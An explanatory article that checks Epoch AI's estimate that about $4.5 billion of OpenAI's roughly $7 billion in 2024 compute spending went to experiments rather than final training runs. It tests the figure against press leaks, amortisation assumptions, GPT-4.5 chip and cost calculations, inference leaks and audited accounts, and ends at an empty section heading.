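# Epoch AI's estimate that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments

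## What Epoch AI claimed, and where the spending figures came from

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on rented computing power in 2024. About $5 billion of that went to research and development, and about $2 billion went to running finished models for users. Epoch AI attributed only about $500 million of the research and development spending to the training runs that directly produced the models OpenAI released. The other $4.5 billion or so paid for trial runs, basic research, data generation and models that were never released.

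Epoch AI collects data on the AI industry, including its chips, finances and model training. It published the estimate under the title "Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments" as a "Data Insight", a short piece built around a single chart. It was among the most viewed of the 73 short pieces the group published in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). The group has a tie to OpenAI, which sponsored FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark described in Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report*. The spending totals, however, came from press reports.

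Epoch AI's estimate combines two claims. The narrow claim is that most of OpenAI's R&D compute spending did not go to final training runs. On Epoch AI's numbers, that is $4.5 billion out of $5 billion, or 90%. The headline claim is that most of OpenAI's *total* compute spending went to experiments, which is $4.5 billion out of $6.8 billion (the unrounded total), or about 66%. The headline claim has less room for error, and it depends heavily on what OpenAI spent on serving users, which doesn't affect the narrow claim. Epoch AI's staff have since tended to lead with the narrow claim. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) restates the OpenAI figures in that form, as does a footnote to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

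Even the narrow claim departed sharply from earlier guesses. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) put the total compute behind a model at 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2. The evidence for this was thin. The developers of OPT-175B, an open language model from Meta, had put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run, and one estimate for Meta's whole AI infrastructure put experimentation at half the size of training. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply a multiple of about ten. The older figure covers the development of a single model, while the newer one covers a whole company's research for a year, including work that led to no product. That difference probably explains some of the gap, though nobody has shown how much.

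### From first trials to public use

Compute means the work that AI chips do, or their capacity to do it. People measure it in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single calculation on two numbers), hours of chip time, or money. Prices for 2024 are usually given per H100-hour, the rental of one Nvidia H100 chip for an hour, which cost about $2. At that price, $1 billion rents about 57,000 of these chips for a year.

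Researchers at a company developing a new language model might first train small models to see which ideas help. They then repeat the promising experiments at larger sizes, because an idea that works on a small model may fail on a big one. Epoch AI calls the trials that prepare for a big run "derisking runs". The researchers may also use an existing model to write training data, known as synthetic data, for the new one. Some of the models they train disappoint, and the company shelves them.

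The final training run then directly produces the version released to the public. Denain and Wu divide this run into pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data, and post-training, which refines its behaviour and skills. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP in the final run, excluding the earlier trials. After release, each answer the model gives a user takes additional compute. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference.

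R&D compute covers all research, trials, data generation and training, including final runs. "Experiments" in Epoch AI's title means all R&D compute except the final runs. This category is broad. If OpenAI had trained a full-size model in 2024, intending to sell it, and then dropped it, the whole cost would count as experiments.

In the dataset from which Epoch AI took its totals, inference spending means the cost of running models to serve users (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025, *AI Companies Documentation*). The cost of running models for research, for instance to produce synthetic data, therefore falls under R&D.

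All these figures are in dollars, and the same spending can yield different amounts of FLOP depending on utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to have lower utilisation than final runs because jobs fail and chips sit idle between them. Experiments therefore probably accounted for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending.

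### The investor documents

In September 2024, OpenAI was raising money and circulating financial documents among possible investors. The New York Times reported on the documents on September 27 in *OpenAI Is Growing Fast and Burning Through Piles of Money* (Isaac and Griffith, 2024). OpenAI expected about $3.7 billion in revenue for the year and a loss of roughly $5 billion, and its biggest cost was the computing power it got through its partnership with Microsoft. CNBC confirmed the revenue and loss figures that evening in *OpenAI sees roughly $5 billion loss this year* (Field, 2024).

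Neither outlet's report that day divided the compute bill into parts. Epoch AI credits its breakdown to reports in the New York Times and The Information, a technology news site. The Information seems to be the more important source. It reported OpenAI's projections on October 9 in Weinberg's *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026* (2024). Kantrowitz writes in *4 Truths About OpenAI's Wild Financial Position* (2024) that OpenAI had sent the projections to various interested parties during the funding round, and that The Information published a good part of them.

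The breakdown had three lines for 2024:

- $3 billion for "compute to train models"
- $1.8 billion for inference
- $1 billion for "research compute amortization"

Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments, although those labels, taken at face value, would put training at more than half of compute spending, $3 billion out of $5.8 billion. Epoch AI first merged training and research into one R&D total, because outsiders do not know where OpenAI draws the line between them. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs independently, model by model, and subtracted that from the total.

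The conclusion depends mostly on the second step. Because Epoch AI puts final runs at about $0.5 billion, it counts as experiments some $2.5 billion that OpenAI itself had labelled as training. That is defensible, since derisking runs are training, and so are runs whose results nobody ever sees. But Epoch AI's year-end summary goes too far when it credits "media reporting" with the finding that most of the compute went to experiments. The press reported how much OpenAI spent on training. Epoch AI inferred that most of this money went to something other than final runs, and that inference is only as reliable as its $0.5 billion estimate.

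### Turning $1 billion into $2 billion

The research line also needed adjusting for amortisation, which means spreading a cost over several years in the accounts. A firm that pays $1,000 today for something it expects to use for two years may record $500 this year and $500 next year. A charge of $1 billion for 2024 may therefore represent more than $1 billion in actual spending.

How much larger depends on the number of years, which the press reports gave only as "multiple". Epoch AI assumed two, doubled the $1 billion, and added the result to the $3 billion for training to reach $5 billion. It had made the same assumption a month earlier in a footnote to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), which says that the meaning of the line is "not entirely clear" and that two years was chosen for simplicity. The footnote adds that its point also holds with four years, but that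 point was a different one, about whether R&D spending rose between 2024 and 2025.

It is unclear what OpenAI was amortising. According to the footnote, firms usually spread the cost of chips over several years, but OpenAI owned hardly any chips in 2024. It may have treated rented research compute as an investment and spread the rent. OpenAI seems to have done something similar elsewhere in the projections. Siegler noted in *OpenAI Must Scale a Massive Money Mountain* that the company's forecast profit for 2026 appeared to depend on spreading training costs over years, though it would still need the cash up front.

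Even if two years is right, doubling gives the exact answer only when the 2024 charge contains nothing from earlier years. Under a two-year schedule with equal instalments, the charge for 2024 is half of 2024's spending plus half of 2023's:

charge for 2024 = (spending in 2024 + spending in 2023) / 2

If OpenAI spent nothing under this heading in 2023, a $1 billion charge means it spent $2 billion in 2024. If it spent the same amount in both years, it spent $1 billion in 2024. The actual figure is probably between the two, because OpenAI was growing fast. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* gives its compute capacity, measured in electrical power, as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 0.6 in 2024. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at about threefold a year. If research spending also tripled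 between 2023 and 2024, the $1 billion charge corresponds to $1.5 billion spent in 2024, which brings R&D to $4.5 billion.

A longer schedule has the opposite effect. A three-year schedule with no earlier spending would turn the $1 billion into $3 billion and raise R&D to $6 billion, but if spending tripled every year, R&D would be about $5.1 billion. As an illustration (the sums are not Epoch AI's), one can hold final runs at $0.5 billion and inference for users at $1.8 billion and see how each assumption affects the two claims.

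| Assumption about the $1 billion charge | R&D compute | Share of R&D outside final runs | Experiments as share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | $4.0 billion | 88% | 60% |
| Two years, spending tripling annually | $4.5 billion | 89% | 63% |
| Two years, no earlier spending (Epoch AI) | $5.0 billion | 90% | 66% |
| Three years, spending tripling annually | $5.1 billion | 90% | 67% |
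| Three years, no earlier spending | $6.0 billion | 92% | 71% |

The doubling is the weakest step in the spending estimate, but it makes little difference. Epoch AI's $5 billion is somewhat high if the schedule was two years and about right if it was three, and both claims hold in every row.

### How far to trust the totals

Epoch AI warns that the figures are not "completely reliable". OpenAI prepared them in September 2024 to win over investors, so the figures for the last quarter of that year are projections. In the dataset behind the estimate, You and colleagues generally rate figures based on press reports with insider sources as "Likely", one step below "Confident".

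As a check, Epoch AI compared the compute total with OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion and lost heavily, so it must have spent much more than $4 billion. That is consistent with around $6 billion of compute if compute was most of its costs. Inference spending of $1.8 billion also leaves a margin of about 50% on that revenue, which Epoch AI finds plausible. The margin comparison is weak support, because inference spending of $1.4 billion or $2.5 billion would also have left a plausible margin.

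The loss allows a slightly tighter check. Revenue of $3.7 billion and a loss of $5 billion imply costs of about $8.7 billion, excluding pay in shares. In a passage that Siegler quotes, The Information reported that OpenAI expected 60% to 80% of each year's spending to go to training or running models. The $5.8 billion in the investor documents is 67% of $8.7 billion, and Epoch AI's $6.8 billion is 78%. Both fall within that range, so the check supports the rough size of the bill but doesn't show whether the doubling was right. *Why does OpenAI need so much money?*, a New York Times article syndicated in the Oman Observer, puts OpenAI's total spending at "more than $5.4 billion a year", which is less than Epoch AI's total for compute alone. But that figure is also hard to reconcile with the revenue and loss that the Times had reported, and it may count costs differently.

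A more serious limit is that the total may not include all the compute used to run OpenAI's models. Microsoft licensed the models for its own products, such as its Copilot assistants, and paid to run them. Epoch AI presumes that the $1.8 billion excludes this spending, and guesses that the missing amount was significant but smaller than OpenAI's own inference bill. If it were just as large, experiments would be $4.5 billion out of $8.6 billion, or 52%, and without the doubling they would be $3.5 billion out of $7.6 billion, or 46%. The headline claim is therefore fairly safe for the compute OpenAI paid for, but much less so for all the compute that went into making and running its models. The narrow claim is unaffected, because Microsoft's inference was never part of R&D.

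## How the cost of the final training runs was estimated

To estimate how much of the $5 billion in R&D compute went to final training runs, Epoch AI first had to decide which runs to count for 2024. Because companies release models some time after training them, it counted the models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 through the first quarter of 2025, a window one quarter later than the calendar year. Epoch AI calls this a "rough heuristic".

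Shifting the release window from calendar year 2024 matters mostly because it brings in GPT-4.5, a very large language model known inside OpenAI as Orion. GPT-4.5 seems to have finished its main training in September 2024, but OpenAI did not release it until February 27, 2025, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (2025). Without it, the estimated cost of final runs would fall from almost half a billion dollars to less than $100 million. The shifted window still matches 2024 training only roughly. Some of the training for models released in spring 2024 may have taken place in 2023, and the window excludes a model that OpenAI trained in late 2024 but released in April 2025.

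### GPT-4.5

For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips and the dates than about the number of FLOP, so it calculated the rental bill directly:

cost = number of chips × days × 24 × price per chip-hour

Each input has a range, with a 10% chance that the true value is below it and a 10% chance that it is above. The ranges are 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. The calculation leaves out utilisation because a rented chip costs the same whether it is busy or idle.

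Multiplying the geometric midpoints of the three ranges gives a central estimate of the cost. Each midpoint is the square root of the product of the low and high estimates. This calculation and the others below are illustrations, not Epoch AI's own. The midpoints are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour, which give about 185 million H100-hours and a cost of about $390 million. Using all three low estimates gives $130 million, and using all three high ones gives $1.19 billion.

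Those two extremes are much less likely than the 10% attached to each input might suggest. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all three exceed their high estimates is one in a thousand. The cost could also exceed $1.19 billion in other ways, such as a huge cluster at an average price, but if each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the total chance of exceeding it is only about 1 in 70. On the same assumptions, the cost has an 80% chance of being between about $205 million and $750 million. The range may be narrower still, because a company with a set amount of training to do needs fewer days if it has more chips.

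Denain and Wu, who later applied Epoch AI's approach to two Chinese companies, handle this problem with a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this 50,000 times. The spread of the totals is the margin of error.

The dates are fairly well supported. OpenAI (2024) announced in May of that year that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model", though it did not name the model. Bloomberg reported in November that Orion had completed its initial training in September, according to Slashdot's *AI Companies Hit Development Hurdles in Race for Advanced Models*. May 1 to September 30 is 153 days, so the high estimate of 165 days allows for a slightly earlier start or later finish. Post-training after September would add to the cost, but probably not much. In an earlier piece on GPT-5, Epoch AI put GPT-4.5's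 post-training at around $2 million, a hundredth of its figure for pre-training.

The number of chips is less certain. Epoch AI took it from satellite images of Microsoft's data center in Goodyear, Arizona, and from a third-party estimate, probably by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Dylan Patel of that firm said in an interview quoted by Windows Central that OpenAI already had a cluster of 100,000 chips in Arizona, which matches the high end of the range. But his firm's later report, *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025), suggests that the site was smaller in the summer of 2024. According to the report, the site had H100s in 2023, gained a second building with the newer H200s in 2024, and gained two more buildings in 2025, for a total of about 130,000 chips.

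Epoch AI's later timeline, *Microsoft Goodyear*, updated in July 2026, puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 29,000 H100s from April 2023 until January 2025, when a second building doubled it to 58,000. If that is right, Goodyear had fewer chips during the GPT-4.5 run than even the low estimate of 40,000. However, Epoch AI estimated the opening dates by interpolating between satellite images, so the second building may have opened early enough for the run, which would be consistent with the SemiAnalysis account.

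Goodyear may also not have been the only site. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in a company podcast excerpted in *GPT 4.5* that the compute for GPT-4.5 "was not available as part of one cluster" and that the team had to train across several. So the number of chips in Arizona isn't an upper limit on the number used, though it is the best evidence available on the scale of the run. At the midpoint duration and price, a run on 29,000 chips would cost about $180 million, and one on 58,000 about $360 million. Correcting the estimate for a smaller Goodyear site would therefore lower the cost of final runs and strengthen the narrow claim.

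Other published figures for the cost of GPT-4.5 fall on both sides of $390 million. Epoch AI gives about $200 million for pre-training in the piece where it used $2 million for post-training. But in a footnote to the same sentence, it expects the cost to be only slightly below that of xAI's Grok 4 model, which it puts at around $500 million. Seetharaman (2024), in *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, gives about $500 million for each of several Orion runs.

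### The other models

For everything else OpenAI released in the window, Epoch AI started from a range of FLOP and converted it to dollars. Denain and Wu write out the conversion:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The first part of the formula gives the number of chip-hours, because peak speed is in FLOP per second and an hour has 3,600 seconds.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o, the general-purpose model OpenAI released in spring 2024, took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a geometric midpoint of about 2.2 × 10²⁵. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, a common number format for training. At 30% utilisation, it performs about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. At that rate, the midpoint estimate would take about 21 million H100-hours. At $2.12 per hour, the run would cost about $44 million, or a ninth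 of the figure for GPT-4.5.

The FLOP range is an educated guess, because OpenAI has not published the number. Epoch AI notes in its list of the largest models that several developers disclose too little for a direct estimate. The midpoint is plausible, since it is almost the same as the 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP that SemiAnalysis gives for the original GPT-4.

The remaining ranges are wider. For Sora Turbo, a video generator, the high estimate is a hundred times the low one. The o-series models, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, presumably started from GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini. Epoch AI therefore counts only the extra training, at 1% to 30% of the compute of those base models. The low end matches its view that post-training traditionally took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the high end allows for the rapid growth of post-training that began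 with reasoning models. The last group consists mainly of updates to GPT-4o, such as its image generator.

The table below applies the formula to all of these at 30% utilisation. The low column uses the low estimates and $1.50 an hour, the middle column the midpoints and $2.12, and the high column the high estimates and $3.

| Model | FLOP range | Low | Midpoint | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | (chips × time) | $130 million | $392 million | $1,188 million |
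| GPT-4o | 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ | $14 million | $44 million | $140 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | $1 million | $6 million | $28 million |
| Sora Turbo | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | $1 million | $20 million | $281 million |
| o-series | 1% to 30% of base models | under $1 million | $3 million | $51 million |
| Updates and others | 1% to 100% of GPT-4o | under $1 million | $4 million | $140 million |
| Total | | $147 million | $470 million | $1,828 million |

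The midpoints add up to about $470 million. This is close to Epoch AI's own result, which Denain and Wu give as 9.6% of R&D compute, or about $480 million. GPT-4.5 accounts for more than four-fifths of the $470 million, so only a very large error in another model's estimate would change the total much.

The formula also gives a rough check on GPT-4.5 that doesn't depend on Arizona. In the podcast, Tootoonchian said the team was aiming for "another 10x jump" after GPT-4. Ten times GPT-4's compute is 2.15 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which at 30% utilisation takes about 200 million H100-hours and costs about $430 million. This is close to the $390 million estimate, but it offers only limited support because the tenfold jump may include gains from better algorithms, in which case the raw compute was smaller.

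### Could final runs have taken most of the money?

The narrow claim is false only if final runs cost more than $2.5 billion, over five times Epoch AI's figure. Using every high estimate at once gives about $1.8 billion, or 37% of R&D compute. That is also less than half of the $4 billion that remains if one drops the adjustment for amortisation.

The weakest assumption in that sum is the 30% utilisation. Denain and Wu use 15% to 35% for ordinary training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections between chips. At 15%, every model in the table except GPT-4.5 costs twice as much, and the high total comes to $2.47 billion, just short of half. Utilisation may be even lower for reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning, making many attempts at a task and learning from the ones that score well. Most of that work is inference, which uses chips less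 efficiently, and Denain and Wu use figures as low as 5% in the main text of their analysis. With 5% for the o-series and 15% for the other models, the high total reaches about $2.7 billion, which is more than half, so the narrow claim fails.

But reaching that figure requires several unlikely assumptions. GPT-4.5 must have been trained on 100,000 chips for 165 days at $3 per chip-hour, Sora Turbo must have used twice as much compute as the high estimate for GPT-4o, and OpenAI must have used its chips inefficiently throughout. If only the price changed and every other input stayed at its midpoint, OpenAI would have had to pay more than $11 per H100-hour to reach the figure. If only the size of the GPT-4.5 cluster changed, the run would have needed about 390,000 H100s for four months. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) put the leading training clusters at 100,000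 chips in September 2024, with clusters of more than 300,000 planned for 2025.

The estimate also depends on which runs count as final. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI conducted at least two large training runs for Orion, each lasting several months. Epoch AI's definition counts the second as an experiment. Counting both as final runs, at half a billion dollars each, would raise the total for final runs to about $1.1 billion, or 22% of R&D compute spending. It would take five such runs to pass $2.5 billion, half of the R&D total, and five runs of several months each on OpenAI's largest cluster would not fit into a year.

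The claim that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments would be false if the final runs cost more than about $1.6 billion, because experiments would then make up less than half of the $6.8 billion total. If every high estimate were correct at once and utilisation were 30%, the share for experiments would be 47%, but that case is very unlikely. If there were two Orion runs at half a billion dollars each, experiments would still make up 58%.

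### What the remaining $4.5 billion contains

The $4.5 billion for experiments is only what remains after subtracting the other costs from the total. At $2.12 an hour, it would be enough to rent about 240,000 H100s continuously for a year, so OpenAI must have run the experiments on far more chips than the Arizona site had.

Part of the remainder certainly went to trials for GPT-4.5. One of the podcast excerpts in *GPT 4.5* mentions "a number of very large de-risking runs", and a speaker quoted in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* says work on the project began "like a year before we even started training the run itself". No speaker in these excerpts gives a cost. An abandoned Orion run that cost half a billion dollars would account for about a ninth of the remainder.

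Synthetic data is another part, even where OpenAI used it directly to train a released model. Seetharaman describes OpenAI turning to custom data from human experts and AI systems because good public data was running short. Epoch AI points out that if a large model writes the training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute that trained the larger one.

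Idle chips and failed jobs also account for some of the compute, and Epoch AI's two methods treat these losses slightly differently. For GPT-4.5, time lost during the run counts towards the final run, because the calculation covers every chip for every day. For the other models, the final run includes only as much lost time as the assumed utilisation allows, and any further loss counts towards the remainder.

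The remainder also includes models that OpenAI had trained but not released by the end of March 2025. Some of these were ordinary products awaiting release, so "experiments" is a poor name for them. Delaying a large release by a year could move hundreds of millions of dollars from final training runs to experiments without any change in how OpenAI did its research.

Readers on an online forum have objected that the estimate is of little use for understanding fundamental research, because it cannot separate risky work that may take years to produce results from work that OpenAI could quickly turn into a product. They add that it does not show how many partial or full runs go into one model, or what share of GPT-4.5's total cost went to the final run. They also find it unclear whether "unreleased models" means failures or models that were not out yet.

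The last point has an answer, since the subtraction puts both in the remainder. The rest of the objection is correct. These figures would be the same whether a company spent the entire $4.5 billion on tuning its next chatbot or on basic science. This doesn't weaken the narrow claim, which is only about where the money did not go, but it means the 90% doesn't measure how much OpenAI invests in new ideas.

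## Whether later evidence on OpenAI's spending supports the estimate

Epoch AI took its $1.8 billion figure for inference from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. Two other leaks put OpenAI's 2024 inference costs at about twice that. If those leaks are accurate and cover the same costs, the headline claim barely holds. The narrow claim would be weakened only if the extra money came out of R&D spending.

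### The case for a much larger inference bill

The first of these leaks came in July 2024, before the investor documents, when The Information estimated OpenAI's inference costs at $4 billion. Its reporters said the figure came from one person who knew the cluster of servers OpenAI rented from Microsoft (quoted in Willison, 2024). The cluster was equivalent to 350,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. The equivalent of about 290,000 A100s, or 83% of the cluster, was running ChatGPT.

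That share is too high to cover all of OpenAI's compute in the summer of 2024. An H100 has about three times the peak speed of an A100, so the remaining 60,000 chips were worth about 19,000 H100s. The GPT-4.5 run was probably under way by then, and it needed more than that even on the lowest estimate of the Arizona site. The source may have been describing a cluster that OpenAI used mainly for inference, or OpenAI's compute before the run began.

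The $4 billion could still be right, depending on what OpenAI paid per chip-hour. For 290,000 chips running for a year, it works out to $1.57 per A100-hour. But if "equivalent" refers to computing power, and OpenAI paid about $2.12 per H100-hour, the same capacity would cost only $1.7 billion. The chip count is therefore about as consistent with Epoch AI's figure as with $4 billion.

Better evidence appeared in November 2025, when Zitron published figures from documents on OpenAI's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*. According to the documents, OpenAI's inference spending in 2024 was $547 million in the first quarter, $748 million in the second, $1.005 billion in the third and $1.467 billion in the fourth. The total is $3.77 billion, slightly more than OpenAI's revenue for the year. These are accrual figures, which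 count costs in the quarter when OpenAI incurred them, regardless of when it paid. Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment.

The Azure figures for the first three quarters of 2024 add up to $2.3 billion, half a billion more than the investor documents gave for the whole year, so the documents' projections for the last quarter can't explain the difference. Either one set of figures is wrong or the two sets count different things.

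The leaked Azure documents list OpenAI's payments to Microsoft after deductions, so the mismatch between those payments and OpenAI's reported revenue is no reason to dismiss the documents' inference figures. OpenAI paid Microsoft $494 million in 2024 under an agreement to share 20% of its revenue. If that were the full 20%, OpenAI's revenue would have been $2.47 billion, not the $3.7 billion in press reports. But The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*, citing TechCrunch, explains that Microsoft also owes OpenAI about 20% of its revenue from Bing and from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. The $494 million is what remains after subtracting that amount.

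The difference may arise because the $1.8 billion in the investor documents leaves out the cost of running ChatGPT for free users. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* that OpenAI's "compute margin", the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users, rose from about 35% in January 2024 to about 52% at the end of the year. On revenue of $3.7 billion, those margins imply a cost of between $1.8 billion and $2.4 billion for paying users alone.

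*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) puts free use at 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025. If the share was the same in 2024, inference for all users would have cost between $3 billion and $4.8 billion that year, a range that includes both leaked figures.

### What the audited accounts can bound

*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* (Zitron, June 2026) published the main line items from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times had independently verified. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), which summarises the newspaper's own report, gives matching rounded figures for 2025.

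| Line in the accounts | 2024 | 2025 | Charged by Microsoft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion | |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion | $6.05 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | $10.59 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | $0.53 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion | $0.04 billion |

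The R&D line of $7.81 billion for 2024 also includes researchers' pay, much of it in shares, so R&D compute must have cost less than that. Epoch AI's estimate of $5 billion would be 64% of the line and leave $2.8 billion for everything else. This is plausible, because salaries for the whole company came to about $700 million that year, excluding pay in shares, according to a report by The Information that Sevilla and colleagues cite.

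The accounts don't give a useful minimum for 2024, because that year's figures don't separate compute from pay, but the 2025 figures allow a rough guess. Microsoft's charges made up 55% of OpenAI's R&D expenses in 2025, and the same proportion in 2024 would be $4.3 billion. This is a little below Epoch AI's figure and close to the $4.5 billion that results from treating the amortised research compute more carefully.

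Some of this compute cost OpenAI no cash. The Decoder, citing TechCrunch, reports that Microsoft credits covered much of the training, while OpenAI paid for inference mostly in cash. The credits still count as expenses. *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report by 财联社 on the same figures, lists them among OpenAI's non-cash costs, along with pay in shares. Estimates of R&D compute based on OpenAI's cash spending would therefore be too low.

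Cost of revenue is harder to interpret. It covers the cost of delivering products to customers, so it can include at most $2.65 billion of inference. The actual amount is probably lower because, as Sevilla and colleagues note, accounting rules would normally put Microsoft's $494 million share of OpenAI's revenue under this heading. Subtracting that share leaves $2.16 billion, about what Muppidi's margins imply for paying users.

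But OpenAI may have recorded free use somewhere else, so inference for all users could have cost more than $2.65 billion. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI counted free use as sales and marketing, since free access is its main form of advertising. They note that The Information first reported $300 million of sales and marketing for 2024 and later implied more than $1 billion. The audited accounts confirm the higher figure. If free use explains the whole difference of $0.8 billion, inference for all users cost between $3 billion and $3.5 billion, depending on where the revenue share was recorded. Pay in shares could explain part of the difference instead, which would make the inference bill smaller.

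The best evidence for a figure near Epoch AI's comes from another set of internal documents, which The Information obtained in early 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, OpenAI's adjusted gross margin was 40% in 2024 and 33% in 2025, and its inference costs quadrupled between the two years. Those margins leave $2.2 billion for inference out of $3.7 billion of revenue in 2024, and four times as much, $8.8 billion, out of $13.1 billion in 2025.

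The $8.8 billion seems to include free use, because paying users accounted for only about $4.5 billion of inference in 2025. If OpenAI calculated the 2024 margin in the same way, $2.2 billion covered inference for all users, and Epoch AI's figure of $1.8 billion was only slightly low. But Muppidi's margins imply that paying users alone accounted for roughly $2.2 billion, which leaves almost nothing for free users. OpenAI may have changed what it counted between 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's figure looks too low for all users, and something near $3 billion is more likely.

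### The missing inference of 2025

The Azure documents and the audited accounts are hard to reconcile for 2025. Zitron gives Azure inference of $2.08 billion, $2.95 billion and $3.65 billion for the first three quarters, or $8.67 billion in total. Yet the accounts list only $6.05 billion of Microsoft charges under cost of revenue for the whole year. If the fourth quarter matched the third, Azure inference for the year came to $12.3 billion, about twice that amount. Late payment probably doesn't explain the gap, since both sets of figures appear to record costs when OpenAI incurred them.

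One hypothesis is that much of the inference was for research. Chips do the same kind of work whether a model is answering a customer, writing synthetic data or attempting problems during reinforcement learning. Microsoft's documents may classify computing by the kind of work, while OpenAI's accounts classify it by purpose. The $10.59 billion that Microsoft charged for R&D is large enough to include the missing amount. If the same was true in 2024, some of the $3.77 billion was R&D compute, and Epoch AI's split could be roughly right.

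Free use recorded as sales and marketing can't be the main explanation. Microsoft charged OpenAI only $527 million for sales and marketing in 2025. Adding that to the $6.05 billion still leaves $2.1 billion of Azure inference unexplained, even though this compares nine months of inference with twelve months of charges. OpenAI may have recorded free use as marketing when it ran on other companies' servers, but that wouldn't explain the gap in the Azure figures.

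OpenAI could also have recorded some free use as R&D, perhaps because conversations with users help it improve its models. This would weaken the headline claim, since part of the apparent research spending would be the cost of serving users. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025 at about $8 billion, which is $2.6 billion less than Microsoft alone charged for R&D. The gap hints that some free use was counted as R&D, but Epoch AI's figure may be too low, and no published source shows that OpenAI records free use this way.

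The Azure documents may also use prices that OpenAI didn't pay, or include computing for models that Microsoft ran for its own customers. All of these explanations remain hypotheses. Research inference probably accounts for at least part of the gap, because OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models. The Azure totals also exceed the audited cost of revenue in both years, which makes a consistent difference in definitions more likely than a single mistake.

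### Checking the total against electrical power

Epoch AI revisited OpenAI's compute in September 2026. It put OpenAI's total cloud spending at $6.8 billion in 2024, the same figure as before, and $16.3 billion in 2025. It compared these sums with the electrical capacity of the data centers OpenAI used, which OpenAI puts at 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025.

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing the disclosed power figure by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, so 0.6 gigawatts could run about 410,000 of them. OpenAI also had older chips that do less work per watt, and the disclosed figure is rounded. Allowing for these and other uncertainties, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the computing power of 384,000 H100s at the end of 2024, with a 90% interval of 276,000 to 485,000.

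Epoch AI's other method estimates OpenAI's rate of spending at the end of 2024 from the totals for 2024 and 2025, then divides that rate by rental prices. This gives 506,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 297,000 to 773,000. For the end of 2025, the two methods almost agree, at 1.74 million from power and 1.64 million from spending. Epoch AI prefers the power method because it needs fewer assumptions.

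This is a check on OpenAI's total compute spending and doesn't directly test how the company divided it. But it gives some reason to doubt that OpenAI spent $3.77 billion on inference in addition to $5 billion on R&D. That would raise the 2024 total to $8.8 billion and widen the gap between the spending-based estimate, which is already higher, and the power-based one. The intervals are too wide to rule this out, but if inference did cost $3.77 billion, there is a fair chance that R&D compute cost less than $5 billion.

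Both methods, like the original estimate, probably leave out Microsoft's own use of OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that including it might raise OpenAI's 2025 compute by around 25%, and by 50% at most. Adding 25% to the 2024 total would lower experiments' share from 66% to 53%.

Epoch AI finds that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Final training runs used some of the R&D half, so experiments probably took less than half of all compute in 2025. The estimate that most compute went to experiments is for 2024 and may not hold for later years.

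### How the headline claim fares

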